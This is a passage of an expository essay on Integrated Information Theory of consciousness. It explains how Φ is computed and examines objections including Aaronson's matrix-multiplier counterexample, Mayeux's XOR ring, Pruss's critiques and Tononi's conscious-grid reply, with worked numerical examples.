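If you wake up and see your body on a bed in a room with white walls, the experience exists for you. It is specific, because the wall looks white. You experience its left and right sides together, and it includes what is in front of you but not the wall behind your head. You can also tell your body from the bed and notice that your body is on it. Albantakis and colleagues do not count space, the flow of time or a sense of self as essential to experience, because they think people can conceive of experiences without them and sometimes have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs.

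The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Choose the units, the states they can be in and the length of a time step. These choices make up the grain. In principle the investigator has no freedom here, because the right grain is the one that gives the most integrated information.
2. Build a transition table. This means putting the system into each of its possible states in turn and recording how probable each next state is.
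3. Take a candidate set of units and hold everything outside it fixed. Find the past state and the next state for which the set's present state has the most intrinsic information, a measure of how strongly the set acts on itself.
4. Cut the set in each permitted way, including cuts that block effects in one direction only. Find the cut that loses the least. The size of this loss is φs, and where the losses for causes and effects differ, the smaller one counts.
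5. Compare φs across all sets that share any units. The set with the highest value is the complex, and none of the sets that overlap with it is conscious.
6. Inside the complex, work out which causes and effects each subset of units has, and where these overlap. Together they form the complex's cause-effect structure. Each piece has its own integrated information, and Φ is the sum over all the pieces.

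The intrinsic information in the third step is the probability of a state multiplied by the logarithm of that probability divided by its probability under chance. When two units copy each other perfectly, their present state makes one next state certain, while chance would give that state a probability of 1/4. The intrinsic information on the effect side is therefore 1 × log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If each unit copies correctly only nine times in ten, the most likely next state has a probability of 0.81, and the intrinsic information falls to 0.81 × log₂ (0.81/0.25), or about 1.37.

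Because of the first factor, a larger system does not always have more intrinsic information. Suppose these unreliable units form a ring in which each copies its neighbour. Intrinsic information rises to nearly 3 bits with nine or ten units, then falls to about 2.1 with twenty and 0.2 with fifty. The present state of a large ring still carries a lot of information about the next one, but it makes no single next state likely. Albantakis and colleagues describe this as a tension between expansion and dilution.

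They show how a complex is chosen using three units, labelled a, B and C. Unit a alone has a φs of 0.06, a and B together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. Because a and B together have the highest value, they are the complex, and C stays outside it even though it interacts with them. Comparing every set soon becomes impractical, since the number of sets grows from seven for three units to more than a billion for thirty.

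### A photodiode with feedback

In 2004, Tononi wrote that you and the photodiode differ in the amount of information, and *Qualia* (2009) still assigns the photodiode 1 bit. In the first version of the theory, one-way connections could also produce integration. Tononi gives the example of a chain of four elements in which each acts only on the next, yet the chain has a Φ of 10 bits and counts as a complex.

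The chain would not count as conscious under later versions of IIT. Its first element has no causes within the chain, its last has no effects there, and blocking the backward direction changes nothing because no signals travel that way. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, accordingly list feed-forward networks, whose signals travel only onward, among the things that are not conscious. An ordinary photodiode that sets off a beep is a feed-forward network. Under earlier versions of IIT, it had very little of what consciousness needs, but the later versions imply that as a device it has none.

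*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), which presents IIT 3.0, adds a second element to the photodiode so that it qualifies as conscious under the theory. The detector D receives input from two lights and from a predictor P, and it turns on if at least two of these three inputs are on. P turns on one step after D does, so it stores a record of what D just detected. Its signal back to D makes D more sensitive to the next light, which serves as a very crude prediction that light will follow light.

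| Lights on | D's next state if P is off | D's next state if P is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off |
| 1 | off | on |
| 2 | on | on |

When exactly one light is on, D copies P and P copies D, so they are the same pair of units that gave 2 bits above. When neither light or both lights are on, P makes no difference to D, so the loop doesn't function even though the wiring is intact. IIT 4.0 holds everything outside a candidate set fixed at its current state. If we apply this rule to the device and treat the lights as outside it, the two elements are integrated only in the middle row of the table. The device would then gain and lose experience as the lighting changed, and would have none when both lights are on.

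Herzog and colleagues used this kind of tiny network against other theories, but IIT 3.0 classes the device as "minimally conscious". Under version 4.0, even a single unit may be conscious. Unit a in the three-unit example has a φs above zero by itself, so it would presumably be conscious if no set containing it scored higher. Barrett and colleagues argue that, if IIT is right, every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious system at any time, though in most places the experience is minimal. The ordinary photodiode would still not see light, but bits of the silicon inside it might feel something. Barrett and colleagues suggest calling such cases "proto-consciousness" if "consciousness" seems too strong, much as Chalmers allowed that a thermostat might have only the makings of experience.

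IIT therefore doesn't need to find a number of parts at which experience begins. The two photodiodes differ in the direction of their connections, and whether a signal ever returns is not a matter of degree. But the feedback photodiode provides no evidence that this difference matters to experience, because nobody believed it was conscious before the theory implied it.

### What makes blue feel like blue

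IIT also includes an account of how a conscious system's experience feels. Tononi's 2004 version compares the chain of four elements with a hub, in which one element acts on the other three. Both have a Φ of 10 bits, and so the same amount of consciousness. But they differ in the effective information between each subset of elements and every other subset. Many more of the hub's values are zero, and one of the chain's values is twice each of its other nonzero values. Tononi proposes that this pattern of relations determines the quality of experience, so the chain and the hub would feel different even when their elements were in identical states.

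He applies the same idea to colour. Blue and red feel different, but they are closer to each other than either is to the blare of a trumpet. The theory predicts more effective information between the neurons for blue and red than between either group and the neurons for sound. A group of neurons contributes blueness to an experience because of its relations to the rest of the complex. If a surgeon rewired only the path from the eyes, activating those neurons would still produce blue, but if she rewired the complex, activating them would feel like something else.

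In IIT 4.0 the relations are those of the cause-effect structure, and Albantakis and colleagues say that an experience is identical to this structure. Chalmers's double-aspect principle instead linked two distinct things by a law. It also left open which of a thermostat's many information spaces matters. IIT at least has a definite rule, which is that only the set with maximal φs counts.

The most detailed application concerns the feeling of space. Barrett and colleagues describe work by Andrew Haun and Tononi on units arranged in a flat grid, where each unit connects to its neighbours. Any patch of adjoining units contributes to the cause-effect structure, because any division of the patch cuts a connection. A set of units with a gap in it does not contribute, because it can be divided at the gap without cutting a connection. The patches overlap in the same way as spots in the visual field,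 and Haun and Tononi hold that the two patterns of overlap are one and the same. A chain of one-way connections gives a structure with a direction, which later work identifies with the feeling that time flows.

If this is right, experience requires no intrinsic qualities. Albantakis and colleagues say their approach should leave no need for intrinsic properties. (They also use "intrinsic" in another sense, to mean that a system has causes and effects within itself.) The quality of blue would belong to the whole complex, and no part of it would have blueness of its own.

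The results on space and time support the identity less than they seem to. Our experience of space consists largely of relations, such as one spot lying inside or beside another, so a theory about relations ought to do well there. Redness seems to be more than a set of relations, and Barrett and colleagues say that work on colour is still under way. Even a perfect match might leave a doubt, because a map can match a city street for street without showing what the city is built of. Defenders of the identity would answer that there is nothing more to an experience than its structure, but they would need to show this for red.

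### Do the axioms support the theory?

Albantakis and colleagues say that the axioms are irrefutably true of every conceivable experience. *Integrated information theory*, an article in the online encyclopedia Scholarpedia, adds that no axiom should need proof or be derivable from another. The philosopher Tim Bayne questioned the whole axiomatic approach in a 2018 paper. Barrett and colleagues recommend the paper but don't take sides.

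Albantakis and colleagues defend the axiom of integration by arguing that anyone who tries to conceive of an experience without unity ends up conceiving of two experiences, each with unity. They may be right, but this sounds like a rule for counting experiences. It would hold even for a person whose sight and hearing were not unified with each other, since we would say that she had two experiences. So the axiom does not establish that everything a person feels at one time is phenomenally unified, and the claim that something physically indivisible must underlie each experience is a further step.

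Exclusion is harder to defend as self-evident. Barrett and colleagues consider it reasonable, but arguably the only axiom that is not obvious from introspection. If part of your brain had a smaller experience of its own, you could not discover this by introspection, because that experience would not be yours. Tononi's first version, in 2004, did not include the axiom and allowed complexes to overlap, so that one element could belong to several.

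The axiom gives IIT 4.0 an answer to Herzog and colleagues' puzzle about connecting two conscious three-neuron networks. Among overlapping groupings, only the one with the highest φs is conscious. As the connections between the networks grew stronger, the six neurons together might at some point have a higher φs than either group of three, and one experience would then replace two.

The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch objects that this conflicts with the axiom of intrinsicality. If a system can lose its consciousness by becoming part of something more integrated, then its consciousness depends on things outside it and does not seem to exist for itself. Barrett and colleagues reply that intrinsicality means only that an experience does not depend on an outside observer's point of view, and that outside matter may still affect whether the experience exists. This removes the contradiction but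 weakens the axiom, which a reader might have taken to mean that a system's consciousness depends on the system alone.

Even if all six axioms are true, they do not entail the mathematics, and Albantakis and colleagues do not say that they do. They call the step from axioms to physical requirements an "inference to a good explanation", and it relies on further assumptions, for example that a physical thing exists only if it has causes and effects. Successive versions of the theory have used different measures of information and different rules about cuts. Albantakis and colleagues now claim that their measure of intrinsic information is the only one consistent with the requirements. Barrett and colleagues think defenders of a fully repaired theory would have to prove the same for the whole procedure.

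The claim that the six requirements are sufficient for consciousness has a separate weakness. It rests on the argument that experience has no other essential properties, so a conscious system needs no others. But a queue at a bus stop has parts in a definite order, as every melody does, and it is not a melody. Similarly, listing what all experiences have in common does not show that a physical system with matching features has an experience. IIT's defenders can reply that they are proposing an identity, which should be judged by how much it explains. That is a reasonable way to defend a theory, but it means the axioms do not protect IIT from counterexamples.

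### Can anyone calculate Φ?

Nobody has calculated Φ for a real physical system, and Barrett and colleagues argue that for most such systems Φ has no defined value. The first problem is filling in the transition table, which requires knowing the probability of each next state given only the present state. Whether we can know these probabilities depends on the grain at which we describe the system.

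A device might run through three internal states in a fixed cycle, with a lamp that is on in the first two and off in the third. If we describe the device only by its lamp, "on" is sometimes followed by "on" and sometimes by "off". The lamp's present state doesn't settle which comes next, but also knowing whether it was on or off a moment ago would. The device is therefore non-Markovian at this grain, meaning that its future depends on its past as well as its present. The instruction to turn the lamp on and record what follows has no single result, because the lamp is on in two different internal states.

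A defender of IIT might reply that we should describe the device by its internal states. Albantakis and colleagues do recommend starting from the smallest units that anyone can observe and manipulate. But under the theory, the right grain is the one with the most integrated information, and we can't identify it if integrated information is undefined for some grains. We could exclude the grains with memory, but Barrett and colleagues say that the grains scientists typically use for brains have memory. Excluding these grains might mean that neurons could never be the units of consciousness, and none of the axioms justifies the exclusion.

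Researchers have suggested other repairs. One is to treat every possible history as equally likely, but then the results do not always settle on a value as the histories get longer. Another is to consider whole future trajectories instead of just the next state, but this leaves the same gap in the calculation. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the only solution may be to define everything from the system's present arrangement, without reference to past or future states. They acknowledge that this would give causal mechanisms a smaller role, which seems a serious drawback for a theory that started from the effects of cutting a system's connections.

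Another problem is that the calculation treats all states as equally likely beforehand, which is impossible for a continuous quantity such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane unless that quantity has strict upper and lower limits. Barrett and colleagues add that the best theories in physics describe continuous fields, while IIT requires separate units that change in steps. They suggest reformulating IIT for fields, but nobody knows whether this can be done.

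Critics object when researchers say they have approximated Φ in a human brain. Newton's theory of gravitation approximates Einstein's because both give a definite path for a rocket, and physicists can work out how far apart the two paths could be. Nobody can do this for a brain measurement and an undefined Φ. The measurements are proxies, as a country's economic output is a proxy for how well its people live.

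These problems are serious for anyone who wants to use IIT to measure consciousness in a patient or an animal, but they matter less for whether integration is sufficient for experience. Φ is well defined for small networks of discrete units without memory, provided we treat the units as indivisible, and a cut that loses nothing is easy to recognise without calculating Φ. A simple network that had a very high Φ and plainly felt nothing would therefore count against the theory even if no one repairs the definition. Scott Aaronson set out to construct such a network.

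## Aaronson's matrix multiplier

*Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* was Aaronson's response, in May 2014, to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had taken up IIT and challenged Aaronson to back his doubts about it with a calculation. Aaronson came up with a machine that only multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, and whose Φ grows without limit as the list gets longer.

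### The Pretty-Hard Problem

Aaronson judged IIT by a more modest task than solving the hard problem, which he thinks no scientific theory could do. The task, which he named the Pretty-Hard Problem, is to determine which physical systems are conscious from their physical organisation alone, and to agree with common sense wherever common sense is clear. Most humans are conscious, for example, and so are dogs and horses, though less so. Rocks, livers, colonies of bacteria and the digital computers of the time are not, or hardly. If a theory got these cases right, we could then apply it to octopuses, fetuses and patients with brain damage.

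Aaronson relies on common sense because no instrument detects consciousness. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) says we can only go by logic, simplicity and how people use the word "consciousness" in fairly clear cases. A reader of the original post objected that common sense would have rejected quantum mechanics too. Aaronson replied that physicists trusted quantum mechanics about unfamiliar objects only after checking that it gives the familiar results for familiar ones.

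Defenders of IIT prefer to test it on people rather than on simple machines. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, argues that theories of consciousness can be validated only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, does not advocate IIT but agrees that a theory's strange implications about simple machines are not decisive. He thinks we should perhaps accept a theory despite such implications if it fits the human data and is more elegant than its rivals.

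Human data can't show that integration is sufficient, which weakens this reply. Every participant in an experiment has a living brain, a body, memories and much else besides integrated information. Even if experiments showed that experience fades whenever integration does, integration might not be enough by itself. To find out, we would need a system that has integration and little else, and we have only our judgment to tell us whether such a system is conscious.

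Aaronson denies only that a high Φ is sufficient for consciousness, and allows that it may be one necessary condition among many. Virgil Griffith, who had just finished a doctorate under Tononi's collaborator Christof Koch, agreed with him in letters that Aaronson discussed in *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines* (2014). Even the claim that a high Φ is necessary implies that two machines could behave identically while only one of them met the condition. Aaronson finds this bizarre but says he could accept it if IIT's other successes forced him to.

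### Building the machine

Aaronson's machine works like this:

1. It stores *n* numbers, each from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime sufficiently larger than *n*. All arithmetic is modulo *p*, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock.
2. At each step it replaces the whole list by multiplying it by a Vandermonde matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of this matrix is *i*^(*j* − 1), so the second row begins 1, 2, 4, 8. Every new number depends on every old one.
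3. To test a cut between parts A and B, Aaronson randomises A's old numbers while holding B's fixed. If *p* is large enough, every block of a Vandermonde matrix has full rank, which means that it passes on as much information as a block of its size can. The effective information from A to B is therefore log₂ *p* bits multiplied by the size of the smaller part, and the same amount goes from B to A.
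4. Dividing the total by the size of the smaller part gives 2 log₂ *p*, whichever cut we chose.

Every cut loses as much information as a cut of its kind can, so the machine seems to be as integrated as possible. But Φ is undefined here, because it is the undivided total across the weakest cut, and all the cuts tie for weakest even though their undivided totals differ. These totals range from 2 log₂ *p*, when one number is separated from the rest, to *n* log₂ *p*, when the cut splits the numbers evenly.

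Aaronson broke the tie by keeping only the first half of the matrix's rows and using each of them twice. (For this he assumes that *n* is a multiple of 4.) Half of the new numbers are now duplicates of the others. A cut down the middle that keeps each number with its duplicate loses only half of what it lost before, and this makes it the weakest cut. The result is

Φ = (*n*/2) log₂ *p*,

which is half of all the information the machine can hold.

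To show that no lopsided cut is weaker than an even one, Aaronson uses the fact that any *k* of the new numbers include at least *k*/2 different ones. If the smaller part contains a fraction *c* of the numbers, the score after division is at least ½ + min(1, 1/(2*c*) − ½), in units of log₂ *p*. This bound is 1 for an even cut and higher for any other, such as 1.5 when the smaller part contains a quarter of the numbers.

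Aaronson calls the repair an "ironic little hack", because he gave the machine a definite and very high Φ by making it less integrated. This is a fair complaint about the definition of Φ, but it does not affect his main argument, which depends only on a simple machine having a high score.

### Four numbers modulo 11

With *n* = 4 and *p* = 11, the repaired matrix has the row (1, 1, 1, 1) twice and the row (1, 2, 4, 8) twice. If the machine holds *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄, the update is:

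- new first and second numbers: *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ (mod 11)
- new third and fourth numbers: *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 4*x*₃ + 8*x*₄ (mod 11)

The list 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the sums 10 and 49. Since 49 is 5 more than a multiple of 11, the new list is 10, 10, 5, 5.

One number modulo 11 carries log₂ 11, or about 3.46, bits, so the machine can hold 13.84 bits in all. There are seven ways to cut it in two, and they are of three kinds:

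| Cut | A to B | B to A | Total | Total divided by size of smaller part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 against 3, 4 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 6.92 | 3.46 |
| 1, 3 against 2, 4 | 6.92 | 6.92 | 13.84 | 6.92 |
| 1 against 2, 3, 4 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 6.92 | 6.92 |

In the top row of the table, randomising *x*₁ and *x*₂ affects the new third and fourth numbers only through *x*₁ + 2*x*₂. These two numbers always match, so the second adds no information. The even cut in the middle row puts the matching numbers on opposite sides. The new second number contains *x*₁ + *x*₃ and the new fourth contains *x*₁ + 4*x*₃. Together these sums determine *x*₁ and *x*₃, so twice as much information crosses the cut. The other even cut, 1, 4 against 2, 3, gives the same figures, and all four ways of isolating a single number give the figures in the bottom row.

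The cut between the pairs has the lowest score after division, so Φ is 6.92 bits (half of 13.84), that cut's total before division. A cut that isolates one number has the same total before division, but its score after division is twice as high because its smaller part has only one number.

With the original Vandermonde matrix, all seven cuts would score 6.92 after division, and Φ could be either 6.92 or 13.84.

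### Codes and expander graphs

The original machine evaluates a polynomial. The old numbers are the coefficients, and each new number is the polynomial's value at one point. In the example, the list 1, 2, 3, 4 stands for 1 + 2*t* + 3*t*² + 4*t*³, which equals 10 at *t* = 1 and 49 at *t* = 2. Engineers use polynomials this way in Reed–Solomon codes, which protect the data on CDs and DVDs. The disc stores more values than the polynomial has coefficients, and since any *n* values determine all *n* coefficients, the player can recover the data when a scratch destroys some of the values. The code works because every part of the output depends on every part of the input. This dependence also gives the machine a high Φ, but Aaronson sees no reason to think that a DVD player is conscious.

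If *n* were about 10¹⁴, Φ would exceed 2 × 10¹⁵ bits, which Aaronson says is above any plausible upper bound for a human brain. He is right on the early measure, at least if we treat neurons as on-off units. A system of such units cannot have more bits of Φ than it has units, and a brain has under a hundred billion neurons.

He also writes, less convincingly, that existing computers could easily handle this many numbers. Tononi insists that only physical circuits have Φ and that a matrix, being an abstraction, has none. An ordinary computer works through a large multiplication a few numbers at a time, and its circuits need not be integrated in the way the matrix is. A circuit that did the whole multiplication at once would have to connect every number to every other, which takes 10²⁸ connections when *n* is 10¹⁴.

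Aaronson answers that much sparser circuits also integrate information well. An expander graph is a network with few connections in which any group of points still connects to a larger group. The kind he describes has *n* inputs and *n* outputs, and any *k* inputs connect to at least (1 + ε)*k* outputs, or to all *n* if that is fewer, for some fixed positive ε. Three wires per gate are enough, however large the network is. If each gate is an XOR gate, which turns on when an odd number of its inputs are on, the circuit resembles those used for low-density parity-check codes, another common way to correct errors. Aaronson did not prove that such a circuit has a high Φ, but he said he felt safe in asserting that someone could build one that does.

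Since each gate needs only a few wires, we can keep adding gates, and Φ keeps growing. One reader objected that a large expander might be impossible to build because the wires would not fit. Aaronson replied that brains have the same problem, which is why the cells that do the processing lie near the surface and the middle is mostly wiring. If geometry limits Φ in circuits, it also limits Φ in brains, and a circuit can be made larger than a brain.

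Computer scientists had already learned that integrating information doesn't require large circuits. In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that functions that integrate information thoroughly need circuits whose size grows faster than the number of inputs. He later refuted this by finding highly connected networks whose size is proportional to the number of inputs. Aaronson's view of IIT is that the brain might be an expander, a sparse but highly connected network, without every expander being a brain.

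In his 2019 talk, Aaronson concluded that any theory on which enough interconnection or complexity produces consciousness is doomed. His argument doesn't establish this, because he has shown only that simple devices can be highly interconnected, and someone willing to call those devices conscious can keep the theory. He also suggested other conditions that might be necessary, including intelligent behaviour, unpredictability to outside observers and the constant amplification of microscopic events into permanent records.

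### Does the argument work against later versions?

Aaronson used a simplified form of an early Φ, although version 3.0 of the theory had already appeared. Tononi noted this in his reply but did not base his argument on it. The later versions differ in ways that affect the construction.

Feed-forward systems now have a Φ of zero, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes, so a circuit that multiplied a list only once would not count as conscious. Aaronson gets around this by feeding the result back in and repeating the multiplication indefinitely. The small machine above would then go from 10, 10, 5, 5 to 8, 8, 2, 2 and so on, through ten different states before it repeated. He expects the integrated information to be the same as before, and on his measure it is, because that measure depends only on the update rule and the present state.

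Calculations for tiny networks suggest that XOR gates also score well under version 3.0. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) reports Φ for networks of three gates in each of their eight states. Three XOR gates had an average Φ of 3.0, compared with about 2.57 when an AND or OR gate replaced one of them. However, results for three gates are weak evidence of how Φ behaves in large circuits.

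Version 4.0 makes the task harder because a machine's Φ counts only if the whole machine has a higher φs than any of its parts, and a high value of one does not guarantee a high value of the other. Albantakis and colleagues describe six units in a one-way loop that form a complex with a φs of 1.74, but whose cause-effect structure contains few relations. Six units wired differently had a Φ of 6,747. Aaronson did not show that his multiplier has a higher φs than all its parts. The 2004 definition of a complex had no similar requirement.

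Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, fills this gap with a different machine. It is a ring of *N* on-off units, each of which applies XOR to itself and its next two neighbours in the clockwise direction. Mayeux proves that if *N* is at least 8 and not a multiple of 3, the whole ring has a φs of at least 4 in every state, while every smaller set of its units stays below 4. The ring is therefore a complex. When all the units are on, its Φ is at least

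2^⌊*N*²/8⌋ × 2^(−*N*)/(2*N*) − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This comes to more than 26 million for 20 units and about 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for 40. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has verified both results.

Φ grows so fast because every stretch of three or more neighbouring units has causes and effects of its own. Many of these stretches overlap at each unit, and every group of overlapping stretches adds a little to the sum. With 20 units, at least 81 stretches pass through each unit, and 81 stretches form about 2⁸¹ groups. On the 2004 measure the same ring has at most 4 bits, whatever its size, because when we cut it in half, only two units on each side read from the other. So the later version of IIT is still open to this kind of example, and it gives an enormous score to an even simpler machine.

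Version 4.0 also handles ties differently. In Mayeux's formalisation, if several cuts tie for weakest, φs is the largest loss among them. A similar rule in the early theory would have given the original Vandermonde machine a Φ of *n* log₂ *p*, and Aaronson would not have needed to repeat any rows.

It is less clear that such a machine would outscore a human brain under version 4.0. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2023) shows that *N* units can have as many as about 2^(2^*N*) relations among them. A system of 100 units that came near this limit would have a higher Φ than a ring of a hundred trillion units. Nobody has shown that any large system comes near it, and nobody knows where a brain would fall. A big enough ring would still exceed the brain's Φ, whatever that is, but it might need more units than the universe has atoms.

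### Same result, much less Φ

Aaronson argues that a system can have integrated information without consciousness. In *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Pruss raises a separate objection. He doubts that Φ even measures integrated information.

Pruss considers circuits in which each output depends on only a few inputs, as in Aaronson's expanders. Normally all the outputs update together. Pruss adds a small counter that holds the address of one output. At each step the machine updates only that output, then the counter moves to the next. With a million outputs, the counter needs 20 binary digits. After a million very fast steps, every output is exactly what it would have been if they had all updated together.

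But Φ is much lower for the new machine. Suppose we cut it into two halves and try to predict what one half will do next. At most one output is about to change, so we need at most the address and the few inputs that this output depends on from the other half. Φ is therefore at most a little over 20 bits, whereas it might have been many thousands before. Pruss finds it intuitive that the two machines integrate information equally, since they produce the same result from the same inputs. A commenter on his post adds that, with extra memory, the trick works for any deterministic system.

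A defender of IIT can accept the difference, because the theory is about how the parts of a system affect one another, and in the second machine they do so much less at any moment. This is consistent with Tononi's insistence on physical circuits, but it makes "integrated information" a misleading name, because a machine can have hardly any integrated information however thoroughly it combines all its inputs.

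Pruss suggests counting many steps as one and using the number of steps that gives the highest Φ. He worries that this might make the weather more conscious than we are, since almost every part of a weather system affects every other over a long enough period. IIT 4.0 already has a similar rule, which selects the time step that gives the most integrated information, so his worry may apply to the current theory too. It is hard to say whether it does, because in IIT 4.0 a system loses intrinsic information if its present state makes no single next state likely.

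### Does more Φ mean more consciousness?

Aaronson objects to IIT's implication that simple machines could be far more conscious than people. He does not mind if a theory implies that they are slightly conscious. Griffith had compared IIT to the discovery that even the coldest things we touch contain a lot of heat. Aaronson answered that IIT is more like a theory of heat that implies an ice cube is hotter than the Sun.

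Aaronson's objection assumes that more Φ means more consciousness, and Pautz asks what "more" means here. One experience can be more intense than another, as hearing a rock concert is more intense than hearing a faint noise. It can have more complex content, as seeing a Paris street does compared with smelling mint. It can be more determinate, as when someone sees a tomato straight ahead instead of at the edge of vision. More of it can be available for thought and action. One creature can also be capable of more kinds of experience than another.

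Pautz argues that the first two cannot be what IIT's defenders mean, because Tononi says that a person staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious. Determinacy and availability have a maximum, whereas Φ does not. The range of possible experiences has no obvious maximum, but it does not fit well either, because the three XOR gates always have the same range of possible states, yet their Φ is 1.875 in half of those states and 4.125 in the other half. Until someone says what the amount of consciousness is, we can't tell what it would mean for a machine to have a billion times more than a person.

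Barrett and colleagues use a similar point to defend IIT. They propose to describe a system's consciousness along several dimensions, such as its average Φ over time, how much its cause-effect structures vary and how complex those structures are. They consider a large flat grid of inactive logic gates, which has an enormous Φ. If nothing disturbs the grid, it never changes, so its experience doesn't change either. They suggest that it would have a single experience when someone assembled it and no more after that. Because its structure is uniform, the experience would be of empty space. The grid would therefore score high on only one of these three dimensions, and they call its consciousness minimal.

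This reply works for Mayeux's ring in the state for which he calculated Φ, because when all the units are on, they stay on. It works less well for Aaronson's multiplier, whose state usually keeps changing as it repeats its multiplication. Every number in the multiplier also affects every other, so its wiring is nothing like a flat grid. Nobody has worked out its cause-effect structure, so there is no reason yet to think that its experience would be empty.

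Barrett and colleagues also change the theory in their reply. Albantakis and colleagues identify Φ with the quantity of consciousness, but Barrett and colleagues say it is unclear which aspect of experience Φ captures. They admit it may still seem strange for an inactive grid to have any consciousness, though they consider this a much smaller problem. They also doubt that IIT can capture everything that matters about human consciousness, such as the sense of self or the capacity to suffer. Tononi conceded none of this in his own reply to Aaronson. He accepted that a large expander made of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that a flat grid of them would be too.

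## The grid of logic gates

Tononi answered Aaronson in a 14-page essay, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)*. Aaronson quotes long passages from it in his reply, the blog post *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014). In the flat grid that Tononi accepted as conscious, each gate connects only to its nearest neighbours, and every gate can be off and stay off. Tononi argued that looking at a blank wall can help us see why the grid might be conscious, though most people would take a conscious grid as a reason to give up the theory.

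### A grid in which nothing happens

An XOR gate turns on when an odd number of its inputs are on, so changing one input always changes the gate's next state. Most such changes don't affect an AND gate, which turns on only when all its inputs are on.

If every gate in the grid is off, no gate has any input on, so every gate stays off. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, notes that such a grid can still have integrated information, proportional to the square root of the number of gates, because the measure depends on what the gates would do if disturbed. If you switched one gate on, its neighbours would turn on at the next step. Tononi had already accepted the same point about a brain in which no neuron fires.

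The square root comes from counting the connections that a cut crosses. A grid of 100 gates has ten rows of ten, so a cut down the middle leaves ten gates on the left facing ten on the right. Randomising the left half gives each of those ten gates on the right one random input, so 10 bits cross the cut. Another 10 cross in the other direction, for a total of 20 bits on the 2004 measure. Isolating a single gate loses only 2 bits, but that cut scores higher once we divide by the size of the smaller part, so the weakest cut runs roughly through the middle. In a row of gates, a cut through the middle separates only one pair of neighbours, however long the row is.

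| Number of gates | Φ in a square grid | Φ in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 20 bits | 2 bits |
| 10,000 | about 200 bits | 2 bits |
| 1,000,000 | about 2,000 bits | 2 bits |

A grid is therefore much less integrated than Aaronson's expanders, whose Φ he expects to grow in proportion to the number of gates. A grid would need about 2.5 × 10²¹ gates for its Φ to be certain to exceed a brain's, which is below 10¹¹ bits on this measure. But Tononi's claim requires only that the grid have enough Φ to feel something.

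### What a blank wall looks like

Tononi points out that even an experience of an empty screen contains a great many locations. You are aware, without having to work it out, that some are to the left of others, above them or close to them. He argues that something physical must account for all these relations. A grid of connected elements has the right relations among its parts, whether the elements are on or off. Tononi thinks that the grid creates space from its own perspective, though an outside observer might use it to represent space. Tononi and Koch count this kind of explanation as an advantage over panpsychism, which does not explain why any experience feels the way it does.

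Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, worked the idea out in detail. They use "spot" for any region that you can pick out in your visual field, from the whole field down to its smallest points, and they argue that space feels extended because of how spots relate to one another. Their model is a row of eight units, labelled A to H. Each unit has a strong connection to itself and weaker ones to its neighbours, so it tends to keep its present state. With all eight units off, Haun and Tononi looked for groups of units whose causes and effects do not reduce to those of separate parts. Of the 255 possible groups, 133 qualified. These groups stand in the same relations as spots:

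| Relation | In the visual field | In the row of units |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A spot overlaps itself. | CDE has its cause and its effect in the same units. |
| Inclusion | A spot contains smaller spots. | CDE contains DE. |
| Connection | Two spots overlap, and the overlap is also a spot. | CDE and DEF overlap in DE. |
| Fusion | Two overlapping spots together make a larger spot. | CDE and DEF together make CDEF. |

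Haun and Tononi count 117 of the 133 groups as extended in this sense, and the other 16 have causes and effects in only one unit. They define further features of space from the same relations. The distance between two spots, for example, depends on the smallest spot that contains both. For comparison, they scrambled the row's connections without changing their number. The scrambled network had 153 qualifying groups, but none was extended. So the match depends on the wiring, and the method does not yield space for every network.

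In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti and colleagues (2024) give a parallel account of felt time, based on chains whose connections have a direction. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) explain in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* why time feels different from space. A spot has its cause and effect in the same place, so space feels static. A moment has its cause towards the "now" end of the chain and its effect towards the "then" end, so it seems to slip into what has just passed. In the current theory, a strictly one-way chain cannot be a complex by itself, so it could contribute a feeling of time only as part of a larger conscious system.

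An experience of a blank wall may not contain as much as Tononi says. A commenter on Aaronson's blog objected that the relations between locations may not be in the experience. Perhaps we work each one out when we attend to it, which would fit the finding that people can report more about an image the longer they see it. The same difficulty arises with Sperling's letters, since the whole display might look crisp or mostly like a blur. Haun and Tononi admit that we cannot pick out individual groups and relations by introspection, and that they are inferring that the match continues below the level we can notice.

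Their model also differs from the grid that Tononi defended. Their units respond to their own previous states. If each XOR gate in a row instead responds only to its two neighbours, gates C and E together determine what D will do next, but neither alone gives any information about it. C and E therefore have a joint effect even though they are not adjacent, whereas in a model of space the effects should belong to unbroken stretches of units. Haun and Tononi report that changing the connections and the response rule made no important difference to their results, but they do not discuss this case. A grid of XOR gates might have a high Φ and still not have an experience of space.

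### Seeing a wall and being one

Aaronson first responded that seeing a wall feels like something, but this does not mean that being a wall does. Griffith, in letters Aaronson published a month later, said he had never heard Tononi or Koch suggest anything so silly. Aaronson answered that he did not think they believed it either, but he could not work out what else the passage meant. One of his readers had already offered a better interpretation, which was that some of the brain structures that seem to matter for consciousness look roughly like flat grids, so perhaps other flat grids are conscious too.

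Chalmers, who also commented on the post, set out what he took to be Tononi's argument:

1. The grid has certain properties, such as structure, relations and integrated information.
2. Conscious systems have these properties.
3. Having these properties is sufficient for consciousness.
4. So the grid is conscious.

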